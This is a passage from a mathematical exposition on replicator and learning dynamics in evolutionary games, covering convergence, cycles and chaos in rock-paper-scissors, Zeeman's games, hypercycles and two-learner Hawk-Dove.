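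Each dynamic has its own Lyapunov function. For the best-response dynamic, it is the highest available payoff minus the average payoff, which is 0.16 in Hawk-Dove at x = 0.2. Hofbauer and Sandholm extended the results for all three dynamics to stable games in general. These dynamics converge to the set of equilibria, or to a mix near it in the smoothed case, even in zero-sum games, where the replicator equation can cycle forever.

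Moving toward higher payoffs doesn't guarantee that a population converges to the equilibrium. In a stable game, the direction of the payoffs makes at most a right angle with the direction to the equilibrium. A rule that favours higher payoffs moves the population at an acute angle to the direction of the payoffs. The two angles can add up to more than a right angle, so the population may move away from the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm constructed such a rule for standard rock-paper-scissors. Under their rule, the popularity of each action depends partly on how well the action it beats is doing, and they found that the population cycles from many starting points.

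Local convergence to an ESS is more robust. Sandholm proved that a regular ESS attracts nearby paths under the best-response dynamic and under two broad families of rules in which players compare a candidate action's payoff with that of their current action or with the average payoff. Cressman had already shown this for imitative rules in all but degenerate cases. Since an interior ESS of a matrix game is always regular, a learner near one will usually return to it after a small disturbance, even if its rule only roughly resembles Cross's.

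## Rock-paper-scissors: convergence, endless cycles and collapse toward the edge

Rock-paper-scissors has an interior equilibrium whatever the payoff for a win. If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the equilibrium is an ESS, and a learner that plays against copies of itself converges to it. If a win adds less than a loss subtracts, the learner drifts away from the equilibrium and eventually plays almost only Rock, then almost only Paper, then almost only Scissors, with each phase lasting longer than the one before.

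Let a win pay w, a loss −1 and a tie 0, where w is any positive number:

| | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock earns | 0 | −1 | w |
| Paper earns | w | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors earns | −1 | w | 0 |

(Rescaling for Cross's rule, by adding 1 and dividing by 1 + w, would only slow the motion, so the simpler numbers will do.)

Against the mix x, Rock earns wx₃ − x₂, Paper earns wx₁ − x₃ and Scissors earns wx₂ − x₁. At p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) all three earn (w − 1)/3, so p is an equilibrium for every w. It is the game's only symmetric equilibrium.

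### Spiralling in and spiralling out

Close to p, we can replace the replicator equation by a linear one. Write ξ = x − p for the small displacement, whose entries sum to zero. Every column of the payoff matrix sums to w − 1, so the average payoff doesn't change to first order, and each probability is about 1/3. That leaves dξᵢ/dt = (Aξ)ᵢ/3. Substituting ξ₃ = −ξ₁ − ξ₂ gives

dξ₁/dt = −(1/3)(wξ₁ + (1 + w)ξ₂),

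dξ₂/dt = (1/3)((1 + w)ξ₁ + ξ₂).

The coefficients form a two-by-two matrix with trace (1 − w)/3 and determinant (1 + w + w²)/9. Its eigenvalues λ therefore solve

λ² − ((1 − w)/3)λ + (1 + w + w²)/9 = 0,

and the quadratic formula gives

λ = (1 − w)/6 ± i√3(1 + w)/6.

The imaginary part is never zero, so the mix always circles the equilibrium, from too much Rock to too much Paper to too much Scissors. The real part is the rate at which the distance from the equilibrium grows. It is negative for w above 1, zero for w = 1 and positive for w below 1.

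| w | Real part | Time for one turn | Distance after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1/6 | 7.3 | 0.30 times as large |
| 1 | 0 | 10.9 | unchanged |
| 1/2 | 1/12 | 14.5 | 3.4 times as large |

With w = 1/2, a displacement of 0.01 from the equilibrium grows to about 0.11 in two turns around it. With payoffs rescaled for Cross's rule, a turn takes 21.8 units of time whatever the value of w, or about 2,200 trials for a learner with step size 0.01.

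For w above 1, the ESS test extends the result from the neighbourhood of p to every mixed start. For any ξ whose entries sum to zero,

ξ·Aξ = (w − 1)(ξ₁ξ₂ + ξ₂ξ₃ + ξ₃ξ₁) = −((w − 1)/2)(ξ₁² + ξ₂² + ξ₃²).

This is negative when w is above 1, so p is an interior ESS and attracts every path that starts with all three actions in use.

### Closed orbits when a win pays what a loss costs

At w = 1 the real part is zero, which settles nothing by itself. The terms that the linear equation leaves out could still make the path creep inward or outward. To rule this out, look at the product x₁x₂x₃. The logarithm of each probability changes at the rate (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax, so the logarithm of the product changes at the sum of these three rates. The three payoffs add up to w − 1, and the average payoff is (w − 1)(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁). Hence

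d ln(x₁x₂x₃)/dt = (w − 1)(1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)).

When w = 1 the right side is zero at every mix, and the product never changes.

The product is largest at the equilibrium, where it is 1/27, and zero wherever an action is missing. The mixes with any given value in between form a closed curve around the equilibrium. A path can't leave its curve, and the curve has no rest point where it could stop, so it repeats the same circuit forever. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund had already noted in 1979 that every interior orbit of this game is periodic.

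The equilibrium is neutrally stable. If the learner starts with Rock at 0.6 and the other two actions at 0.2 each, the product of the three probabilities stays at 0.024, and each probability swings between about 0.13 and 0.6 for as long as the learner plays.

This behaviour occurs only when w is exactly 1. The second bracket in the formula equals 3/2 times the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − 1/3)², so it is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. The product therefore always rises when w is above 1 and always falls when w is below 1. *Dynamics of Learning and Iterated Games* (van Strien, 2024) uses the product this way to treat all three cases together. Even when w = 1, finite learning steps push the path outward.

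### The cycle along the edge

For w below 1, the product falls toward zero from every mixed start except the equilibrium, so at any late time at least one action has probability near zero. But the path doesn't converge to any single point on the edge.

When nearly everyone plays Rock, Rock earns about 0, Paper about w and Scissors about −1, so Paper grows at a rate of about w and eventually replaces Rock. Scissors then replaces Paper in the same way, and Rock replaces Scissors. The three corners of the triangle of mixes are rest points, and a path along each edge leads from one corner to the next. This closed chain of rest points and connecting paths is a heteroclinic cycle. A learner that starts inside the triangle follows the cycle more and more closely without ever reaching it.

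The path spends longer near each successive corner. Suppose it enters the area near the Rock corner when Scissors has fallen to 1%, and leaves after a time T, when Paper has risen to 1%. During the stay Scissors shrinks at a rate of 1, so its probability is multiplied by e⁻ᵀ. At the next corner, where Paper dominates, Scissors grows at the rate w. It must make up nearly all of that loss before the path leaves, which takes a time of about T/w. Each stay is therefore about 1/w times as long as the one before.

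With w = 1/2, successive stays last 10, 20, 40 and 80 units of time. By the end of the last one, the rarest action has a probability below 10⁻³⁶.

Gaunersdorfer (1991), in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*, proves that for cycles of this kind in general, the stays near the corners grow geometrically. The time for crossing from one corner to the next barely changes, so in the long run the path spends almost all its time near the corners. This makes its position hard to predict, since two paths that start close together may leave a corner at very different times. Gaunersdorfer also points out that in a real population or a computer simulation, where frequencies can't become arbitrarily small, the state gets stuck at an unpredictable corner. If a mutant or a migrant then brings back a missing type, the cycle starts again.

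Here the learner ends up with a higher average payoff by leaving the equilibrium. With w = 1/2, it earns −1/6 on average at the equilibrium, because a win adds less than a loss subtracts. Near a corner, nearly every game is a tie, so the average payoff is close to 0. Since the learner spends nearly all its time near corners, its long-run average payoff goes to 0.

### Zeeman's theorem for unequal payoffs

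Wins and losses need not be the same for all three actions. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be what the winning action earns against Rock, Paper and Scissors, and let the losing action lose a₁, a₂ and a₃ against them. Ties still pay 0. (If they don't, one can subtract a constant from each column first.) The determinant of the payoff matrix is then

det A = b₁b₂b₃ − a₁a₂a₃,

which is w³ − 1 in the symmetric family. Zeeman proved in his 1980 paper that the sign of the determinant decides the outcome. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the theorem as follows:

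- If det A is positive, the interior equilibrium is globally stable.
- If det A is zero, every path in the interior is a closed orbit around the equilibrium.
- If det A is negative, every path in the interior, apart from the equilibrium itself, approaches the cycle of corners and edges.

The determinant also has the same sign as the payoff at the equilibrium, so players at an attracting equilibrium earn more than they would from a tie.

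Products matter because the length of each stay is a multiple of the one before. Near the Rock corner, Scissors shrinks at the rate a₁, and near the Paper corner it recovers at the rate b₂, so the stay near Paper is a₁/b₂ times as long as the stay near Rock. Over a full circuit, these ratios multiply to a₁a₂a₃/(b₁b₂b₃). If this factor is above 1, the stays lengthen and the path closes in on the edge. If it is below 1, they shorten and the path moves away. This reasoning covers only paths that are already near the edge. With three actions, the replicator equation has no isolated closed orbits, so a path that moves away from the edge cannot settle on a closed orbit further in.

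In the zero case, where b₁b₂b₃ = a₁a₂a₃, a change of coordinates turns the game into a zero-sum game. Dividing each probability by a positive constant and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives new probabilities that also follow a replicator equation, at a different speed, with each column of the matrix multiplied by its constant. One can choose the constants so that each win equals the opponent's loss. Relative entropy from the equilibrium then stays constant in the new coordinates, which keeps each path on a closed curve.

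The determinant's sign depends only on the product of the wins and the product of the losses, so one large win can make up for a small one. Suppose every loss scores −1, while Paper scores 4 against Rock, Scissors scores 1/2 against Paper and Rock scores 1 against Scissors. The wins multiply to 2 and the sizes of the losses multiply to 1, so the determinant is 2 − 1 = 1. The learner converges to (2/15, 6/15, 7/15) from every mixed start, even though Scissors gains less by beating Paper than it loses to Rock.

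Male side-blotched lizards in California compete in a rock-paper-scissors pattern, described by Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*. Orange-throated males take over territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak into the large territories of orange ones, so the frequencies of the three types cycle over the years. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) fitted a replicator model to about two decades of counts in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* and found an attracting interior equilibrium with oscillations of four to five years. Their model assumes a separate gene variant for yellow, but Corl and colleagues found that most yellow males are genetically like blue ones.

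### When the time average converges

The average of the learner's mix over time can behave better than the mix itself. Let z(T) be the average of x from time 0 to time T. Integrating the growth rate of ln xᵢ and dividing by T gives

(ln xᵢ(T) − ln xᵢ(0))/T = (Az(T))ᵢ − (average payoff up to time T).

If the path stays away from the edge, ln xᵢ stays bounded and the left side goes to zero. In the limit, all actions must then earn the same payoff against the average mix. Only the interior equilibrium has this property, so z(T) converges to it. The argument works for any number of actions if the game has a single interior equilibrium.

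On the closed orbit that starts at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the absolute value of the left side never exceeds about 1.56/T, so after 100 units of time no action would earn more than 0.016 per game against the learner's average mix. But whenever the probability of Rock returns to 0.6, an opponent who knows the learner's current mix can earn 0.4 per game by playing Paper.

A learner on a closed orbit hasn't learned to play the equilibrium, because at nearly every moment its strategy is as far from the equilibrium, measured by relative entropy, as it was at the start. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about zero-sum games in general, where a long path may be justified as a whole even though the state at any particular time is not. Whether the average strategy over time is good enough depends on its use. Someone who runs a simulation can record the whole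 path, compute the average afterwards and play that. An observer in the field would need years of data, and even then would know little about the population on a given day. Averaging over many separate populations at one moment would help only if their starting points spread them suitably around the orbit.

### The Shapley triangle

For w below 1, even the average fails to converge. The rarest action's probability falls so fast that the left side of the equation above doesn't go to zero, and the average shifts toward each corner in turn during the long stays there.

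We can work out where it goes by adding up the stays. At the end of a long stay near Rock, take the length of that stay as 1. The stay near Scissors before it had length w, the one near Paper before that had length w², the previous one near Rock had length w³, and so on. Rock's share of the total time is

(1 + w³ + w⁶ + ...)/(1 + w + w² + ...) = 1/(1 + w + w²).

Scissors has w times Rock's share and Paper has w² times Rock's share. With w = 1/2, the average mix is therefore 4/7 Rock, 1/7 Paper and 2/7 Scissors. During the next stay the learner plays almost nothing but Paper, so the average moves in a straight line toward the Paper corner. It reaches 2/7 Rock, 4/7 Paper and 1/7 Scissors, then turns again when the learner switches to Scissors. The average keeps going round a triangle whose corners are these two points and a third at 1/7 Rock, 2/7 Paper and 4/7 Scissors.

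The triangle shrinks to the equilibrium as w approaches 1. Gaunersdorfer credits Zeeman with first noticing, in unpublished work, that such averages don't converge.

This is the Shapley triangle, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 gave an example with two separate players in which fictitious play never converges. Under fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour so far. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), later work has found the same kind of cycle under many other learning dynamics, including exponential weights and the replicator equation.

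In the one-population game, the triangle is the limit cycle of the best-response dynamic. At its corner (4/7, 1/7, 2/7), Rock and Paper both earn 0 and Scissors earns less. Any further move toward Paper makes Paper the only best reply, so the population heads toward pure Paper until Scissors becomes equally good at (2/7, 4/7, 1/7). Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, proved that the time averages of the replicator equation have the same limiting behaviour as the best-response dynamic in this game. They found the same agreement in Shapley's original game and in a three-player version of matching pennies.

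The explanation lies in exponential weights, which Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics*, used to prove a general result. Under the replicator equation, the learner's mix is the softmax of each action's accumulated payoff, apart from a constant for the starting point. The payoff accumulated by action i up to time T is T(Az(T))ᵢ, or T times what the action earns against the average mix. When T is large, even a small difference in (Az(T))ᵢ becomes a large difference in scores, and the softmax puts nearly all the probability on the best action. The learner thus plays almost a best reply to its own past average. That average moves toward the current mix at the rate

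dz/dT = (x(T) − z(T))/T,

so it follows the best-response dynamic approximately, but more and more slowly.

One consequence is that in every symmetric two-player game, if the time average converges from a start with all actions in use, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. For rock-paper-scissors with w below 1, the general result leaves two candidates, the equilibrium and the triangle. Showing that nearly all paths lead to the triangle requires Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer's more direct argument.

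### Mistaking slow movement for convergence

Because of the factor 1/T, an average can appear to have settled when it hasn't. In the last tenth of any run, the average moves at most about a tenth of the way to the learner's current position. With w = 1/2, each circuit of the triangle takes eight times as long as the one before, so doubling the length of an experiment may add only part of one side.

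The triangle can also be so small that averages hide the cycling. With w = 0.9, the learner plays one action almost all the time, and a long enough run would show it switching from one action to the next. But the triangle's corners have probabilities of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so someone who measured only average frequencies, and allowed for some error, would conclude that the learner had found the equilibrium. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2008) studies games with unstable mixed equilibria, in which average play can look like equilibrium play while the players' strategies keep cycling. Experimenters often report averages, so laboratory data could hide cycling too.

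Low regret isn't evidence of convergence either. Up to time T, the total payoff of any fixed action k minus the learner's total payoff is exactly ln(xₖ(T)/xₖ(0)). Since xₖ(T) can't exceed 1, a learner that starts near the even mix never falls more than about ln 3, or 1.1, behind the best fixed action. This bound holds for every w, including w = 1/2, where the learner's mix moves from corner to corner of the triangle and the time average of that mix keeps circling too.

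## Interior equilibria that attract without being evolutionarily stable, and games with no settled end

An interior ESS attracts every learner that starts with all actions in use, but an interior equilibrium can attract learners without being an ESS. One example is the uneven rock-paper-scissors game with its equilibrium at (2/15, 6/15, 7/15). The game's determinant is positive, so learners converge to the equilibrium from every mixed start. However, the two-action bracket for Paper and Scissors is 0 + 1 − 1/2 + 0 = 1/2, and a positive bracket for any pair means the equilibrium is not an ESS.

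Such cases can occur across a range of games. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a family of three-action games that depends on a number α. The interior equilibrium is an ESS when α is between −16 and 3.5, and it still attracts nearby paths, without being an ESS, when α is between 3.5 and 6.5.

### Zeeman's game

In the uneven rock-paper-scissors game, the equilibrium at least attracts every mixed start. Zeeman constructed a game in which it attracts only some of them:

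| | Against action 1 | Against action 2 | Against action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 earns | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Action 2 earns | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Action 3 earns | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Against p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) all three actions earn 2/3, so p is an equilibrium. For a small displacement ξ = x − p, with ξ₃ = −ξ₁ − ξ₂, the replicator equation becomes

dξ₁/dt = (17ξ₁ + 22ξ₂)/9,

dξ₂/dt = −(19ξ₁ + 23ξ₂)/9.

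The trace is −2/3 and the determinant is 1/3, so the eigenvalues are (−1 ± i√2)/3. Their real part is negative, so nearby paths spiral in. One turn takes about 13.3 units of time and leaves about 1% of the original displacement.

But "always action 1" is an equilibrium too, and a strict one, because action 1 earns 0 against itself while the other actions earn −3 and −1 against it. Since it is strict, it is an ESS. A game with an interior ESS has no other symmetric equilibrium, so p can't be an ESS.

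Suppose the probability of action 1 rises slightly above 1/3, with the other two falling equally. Action 1 then earns more than the average, so learning makes it more common still. Its excess probability grows by about a third before it starts to shrink. By then action 2 has become rarer, and action 3 has the highest payoff. As action 3 becomes more common, it lowers the payoff of action 1, which loses 4 against it, and raises the payoff of action 2, which gains 5. Zeeman explains the return to equilibrium by this sequence, in which each action wipes out the advantage of the one before.

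Relative entropy almost doubles during the first part of the chase, so it can't serve to prove convergence here. Near p, the mixes at a given relative entropy lie on a circle, while the path follows an elongated spiral that crosses such circles outward for part of each turn. Zeeman found a different quantity that does rise along every path:

V = x₁⁴x₂⁵x₃⁻¹⁰(10x₃ − 4x₁ − 5x₂).

V is positive when 10x₃ is greater than 4x₁ + 5x₂, and within that region it is highest at p. A path that starts there can't leave, because V would have to fall to zero first, so it converges to p. A learner therefore reaches the interior equilibrium whenever it starts by playing action 3 with probability above 1/3 and each of the other two actions with positive probability.

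Other starting points can lead to action 1 alone. The border between the two outcomes is a single path that begins near "always action 2" and ends at (4/5, 0, 1/5), a saddle that attracts paths from one direction and repels them in another. If actions 1 and 2 start out equally likely, the border lies at a probability of about 0.22 for action 3, according to numerical integration. A learner that starts at (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) therefore converges to p and earns 2/3, while one that starts at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) ends up always taking action 1 and earns 0.

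Zeeman also interpreted the equations as describing three chemicals that affect each other's growth, so whether the chemicals form a lasting mixture could depend on the order in which they are added. *Decompositions of two player games* (2011) gives general conditions for games of this type and constructs an example with four actions.

### The hypercycle

Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle as a model of molecules before the origin of life, in which the kinds of molecule form a ring and each helps the next to reproduce. In the game with three actions, action 1 earns k₁ against action 3, action 2 earns k₂ against action 1, and action 3 earns k₃ against action 2, where all three constants are positive. All other payoffs are zero. At the interior equilibrium, k₁x₃ = k₂x₁ = k₃x₂.

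Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund state that this equilibrium attracts every mixed start, whatever the constants. One can show this with the change of coordinates from the rock-paper-scissors section, which multiplies each column of the payoff matrix by a positive constant of one's choice. Each column here has only one nonzero entry, so we can turn all of them into 1. In the new game,

ξ·Aξ = ξ₁ξ₃ + ξ₂ξ₁ + ξ₃ξ₂ = −(ξ₁² + ξ₂² + ξ₃²)/2,

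which is negative, so the equilibrium is an ESS and every mixed start leads to it. The new coordinates change the speed and shape of the paths but not where they end, so the original equilibrium attracts every mixed start too.

Evolutionary stability doesn't carry over in the same way. It depends on what blends of strategies earn, and the change of coordinates doesn't preserve blends. In the original game, with ξ = (s, t, −s − t),

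ξ·Aξ = −k₁s² − (k₁ + k₃ − k₂)st − k₃t².

This is always negative only if (k₁ + k₃ − k₂)² is less than 4k₁k₃. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund give the equivalent condition that each of √k₁, √k₂ and √k₃ is less than the sum of the other two. If k₁ = k₂ = 1, the equilibrium is an ESS only if k₃ is less than 4.

Take the constants (1, 1, 9). The square roots are 1, 1 and 3, which violate the inequality, and the equilibrium is p = (9/19, 1/19, 9/19). Now let a few mutants use the mix q = (7/19, 2/19, 10/19). Against p everyone earns 9/19. Against q, however, the mutants earn

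q·Aq = (7 × 10 + 2 × 7 + 9 × 10 × 2)/361 = 264/361,

and the residents earn

p·Aq = (9 × 10 + 1 × 7 + 9 × 9 × 2)/361 = 259/361.

So the mutants do better by 5ε/361 at any share ε, and they eventually take over, though very slowly. Starting from 1%, they need about 7,400 units of time to become half the population.

A population in which each member always plays one action doesn't have this problem. Suppose it has drifted to the same average mix q. Action 1 then earns 10/19, action 2 earns 7/19 and action 3 earns 18/19, so action 3 spreads and action 2 declines. But action 3 earns something only against action 2, so its advantage soon disappears. The mutants avoid this because each plays actions 2 and 3 in a fixed ratio. The high payoff from action 3 makes up for the low payoff from action 2, so action 2 can't decline on its own.

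A learner that uses Cross's rule behaves like the population of pure strategists because it can change the probability of each action separately. It returns to p, and near p each turn shrinks a deviation to less than 3% of its previous size.

### Why three actions allow no limit cycle

A limit cycle is an isolated closed orbit. The orbits in rock-paper-scissors with w = 1 aren't limit cycles, because the neighbours of each orbit are closed too. Zeeman corrected Taylor and Jonker, who thought they had found an attracting limit cycle in the game with rows (2, 1, 5), (5, α, 0) and (1, 4, 3), for α slightly above 3. For α between 1 and 4, subtracting a constant from each column turns this game into rock-paper-scissors with determinant 9(3 − α). At α = 3 every interior path is a closed orbit, and for α above 3 the paths spiral out to the edge.

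Josef Hofbauer proved in 1981 that no three-action game has a limit cycle. The proof replaces the probabilities by the ratios y = x₁/x₃ and z = x₂/x₃. The ratio y grows at the rate (Ax)₁ − (Ax)₃, and z grows at the rate (Ax)₂ − (Ax)₃. Dividing both rates by x₃ changes the speed but not the path, and gives

dy/dt = y(r₁ + c₁₁y + c₁₂z),

dz/dt = z(r₂ + c₂₁y + c₂₂z),

with constants that come from the payoffs. These are the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard ecological model of two interacting species.

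Multiplying both right-hand sides by suitable powers of y and z again changes only the speed, and the resulting flow expands areas everywhere, shrinks them everywhere or preserves them everywhere. The region inside a closed orbit flows onto itself, so its area can't change. Closed orbits are therefore impossible if the flow expands or shrinks areas. If the flow preserves areas, closed orbits can exist, but only in continuous families.

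Applied work can use this result to rule out limit cycles in the interior. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) does so for a contest among people who disrupt democracy, people who defend it and a public that punishes nobody. The paper can therefore conclude that paths converge to a mixture of the three behaviours under some payoffs and approach a cycle along the edge under others.

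The result depends on payoffs being linear in the mix of strategies. Kuperman (2026), in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics*, adds a term that lowers reproduction when mates are scarce or individuals are crowded. Rock-paper-scissors can then have both stable and unstable limit cycles.

### Four actions: cycles in which every action survives

With four actions, the ratios follow a three-species Lotka-Volterra system, and the argument about areas no longer works. In Zeeman's example, which he credits to Sigmund and his coworkers, the actions form a ring. Each action earns 1 against the next, ε against the one after that, and 0 otherwise. The even mix is an equilibrium with eigenvalues (ε − 1)/4 and (−ε ± i)/4.

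For ε between 0 and 1 the even mix is an ESS. At ε = 0 the game is a four-action hypercycle, and the payoff advantage of the even mix over the current mix is

((x₁ + x₃) − (x₂ + x₄))²/4.

This is zero whenever actions 1 and 3 together have probability one half, so the even mix isn't an ESS. The even mix still attracts every path that starts from a mixed strategy, because relative entropy falls everywhere except at those points, and a path crosses them without staying on them.

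When ε drops slightly below zero, the even mix becomes unstable and a small attracting cycle appears around it. Zeeman compares its shape to "the seam on a tennis ball". As ε falls further, the cycle expands toward the boundary.

A learner on this cycle never settles, but it keeps using every action. Hofbauer and Sigmund call a game permanent if there is a positive minimum, the same for all starting points, such that every path with all actions in use eventually keeps all probabilities above it. Rock-paper-scissors with closed orbits isn't permanent, because although each orbit keeps some distance from the edge, orbits further out come arbitrarily close to it. In a permanent game, small and rare shocks can't drive an action to extinction.

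Hofbauer and Sigmund give a test for permanence that doesn't require solving the equation. The system is permanent if some mix p that uses every action would earn more than the current average payoff at every rest point on the boundary. The sum of pᵢ ln xᵢ changes at the rate p·Ax − x·Ax, which is positive near these rest points, so the missing actions tend to recover there.

In Zeeman's example we can take p to be the even mix, which earns (1 + ε)/4 against every strategy. For ε between −1 and 0, the boundary rest points are the four pure strategies, with an average payoff of 0, and the two half-and-half mixes of opposite actions, with an average payoff of ε/2. Both averages are below (1 + ε)/4, so the game is permanent although its equilibrium is unstable.

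A permanent game has exactly one interior equilibrium, and the time average of every interior path converges to it. With three actions, the path itself also converges, because three-action replicator dynamics have no limit cycles. Zeeman's three-action game has an attracting interior equilibrium, but some mixed starting points lead to action 1 alone, so an attracting interior equilibrium doesn't guarantee permanence.

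Some four-action games are closer to ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each action in a ring wins 1 against the next, loses 1 against the one before, and ties otherwise. Actions 1 and 3 then always grow at opposite rates, as do actions 2 and 4, so the products x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ never change. Every mix (s, 1/2 − s, s, 1/2 − s) with s between 0 and 1/2 is an equilibrium. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026) proved in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* that all other interior paths in such games are closed orbits, and that nearby paths stay near them.

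Their theorem covers every nonzero four-action game in which one player's win is the other's loss, the determinant is zero, and some actions beat one another in a cycle. The proof uses the relative entropy from each interior equilibrium, which stays constant along each path. Fixing it for two different equilibria confines the path to the intersection of two surfaces, which is a closed curve. Earlier work had already shown that closed orbits fill the interior for rings like the one above, but for the other games it had shown only that paths return close to where they started.

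### Chaos, and what equilibrium explains

Zeeman didn't know whether these games could have strange attractors, on which paths that start close together separate exponentially fast while remaining in the same bounded region. Skyrms (1993), in *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium*, gives strong numerical evidence that they can, with as few as four actions. With three actions chaos is impossible, because the mix moves in a plane and its path can't cross itself. The payoffs in Skyrms's example are:

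| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 earns | −1 | −1 | −10 | 1,000 |
| Action 2 earns | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | 1,000 |
| Action 3 earns | a | 0.5 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Action 4 earns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a = 2.4 the path spirals into an interior equilibrium. The equilibrium becomes unstable between 2.41 and 2.42, and at 2.55 the path settles on a limit cycle. By 3.885 the cycle closes only after two loops, and at 4 only after four. At 5 the motion appears chaotic. Skyrms calculated that at this value the distance between neighbouring paths doubles about every 100 units of time, on average. The example is the game-theoretic counterpart of a strange attractor that ecologists had already found in a three-species model.

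Skyrms concludes that an equilibrium can explain behaviour only if some plausible process leads to it. In this game at a = 5, the equilibrium "is never seen". He proposes that explanations should rest on attractors, which may be equilibria, cycles or strange attractors. He also cautions that an attractor "lives at t = infinity, but we do not". At a = 4, for example, the path looks chaotic for a long time before it settles on its cycle.

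The best defence of equilibrium is the time-average result, which also holds for chaotic paths. At a = 5 the equilibrium is about (0.126, 0.866, 0.007, 0.001), so a chaotic path that stays away from the boundary would use action 2 about 87% of the time in the long run. A few linear equations give this figure, whereas the path itself can't be predicted far ahead. But the equilibrium doesn't explain how the learner behaves at any particular time or why its behavior keeps changing, so Skyrms's objection still holds for anyone who wants to explain more than averages. His caution about long transients also applies to the averages.

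### How far the classification goes

Two games belong to the same class if the paths of one can be stretched into the paths of the other without changing their direction. Zeeman called a game stable if every sufficiently small change in its payoffs leaves it in the same class. For three actions he listed 19 stable classes, counting a class and its time reversal as one, or 33 counting them separately. Five of the 19 have an interior attractor. Zeeman couldn't fully rule out cycles around it in four of the five, but Hofbauer's 1981 theorem did. Immanuel Bomze later classified the remaining three-action games, in which arbitrarily small payoff changes can change the class.

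With four actions, Zeeman counted 114 patterns from the signs of the payoff differences alone, again up to reversal. Hofbauer and Sigmund think a complete classification is out of reach. Small changes in payoffs can matter in practice. The four-strategy version of Maynard Smith and Price's animal conflict that Zeeman studied isn't stable in his sense, and Retaliator attracts only weakly. Removing the ties makes Retaliator a proper attractor, but a mixture of Hawks and Bullies then becomes an attractor too.

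Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, study games with any number of actions and a single interior equilibrium. They solve for the mix at which all actions earn the same payoff, and show that exactly one interior solution exists when certain determinants all have the same sign. In Zeeman's three-action game all three determinants are 3, so the equilibrium is the even mix.

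They then classify the equilibrium by a symmetric matrix B, built so that −ξ·Aξ is half the quadratic form of B in the first n − 1 entries of ξ. The equilibrium is an ESS exactly when B is positive definite, meaning that this form is positive for every nonzero ξ. If the form is negative for every nonzero ξ, every other interior path goes to the boundary. Both statements are correct, but they only restate the ESS test and its reverse.

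Chen and colleagues leave open the case where the form takes both signs and the case where it is sometimes zero and otherwise negative. Relative entropy settles the second case. It never falls when the form is never positive, so no path that starts away from the equilibrium can converge to it. Chen and colleagues suggest that some paths may still converge in this case, and give as an example the game with rows (0, 3, −1), (3, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 0). But the B of this game has eigenvalues 6 and −6, so its form takes both signs and the game belongs to the first case.

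In the remaining case, the form takes both signs, which doesn't determine whether a learner converges. In Zeeman's three-action game, where −ξ·Aξ is 8ξ₂² − 5ξ₁², the equilibrium attracts nearby paths. In the game Chen and colleagues misplaced, the equilibrium is a saddle and almost all nearby paths leave. The eigenvalues of the replicator equation at the equilibrium usually do determine whether a learner converges, but only for learners that start close to it.

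## Two separate learners

In the games so far, the learner's opponent has always used the learner's own current mix. If the opponent is another learner, it has a mix y of its own, and the two mixes follow the two-population equation from the theorem of Börgers and Sarin, with payoff matrices A and B:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay) and dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ((Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx).

The payoffs of the first learner's actions now depend only on y. If the first learner plays Hawk too often, Hawk stays just as profitable for it until the other learner reacts. A learner that meets copies of itself has no such delay, which is why it converges and two separate learners do not.

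### Hawk-Dove

Let x and y be the two learners' probabilities of Hawk. Hawk's lead over Dove is (1 − 2y)/3 for the first learner and (1 − 2x)/3 for the second, so

dx/dt = (1/3)x(1 − x)(1 − 2y),

dy/dt = (1/3)y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

The point (1/2, 1/2) is still a rest point. For small deviations a = x − 1/2 and b = y − 1/2, the equations become da/dt = −b/6 and db/dt = −a/6. Adding and subtracting them gives

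d(a + b)/dt = −(a + b)/6 and d(a − b)/dt = (a − b)/6.

The eigenvalues are therefore −1/6 and +1/6. If both learners play Hawk slightly too often by the same amount, they return to the equilibrium at the same rate as a learner that meets itself. But any difference between them grows by about a sixth per unit of time, so the equilibrium attracts only the paths on which x = y. Under Cross's rule, two learners can't stay on that line even if they start there, because each updates on its own randomly chosen action and the payoff it receives.

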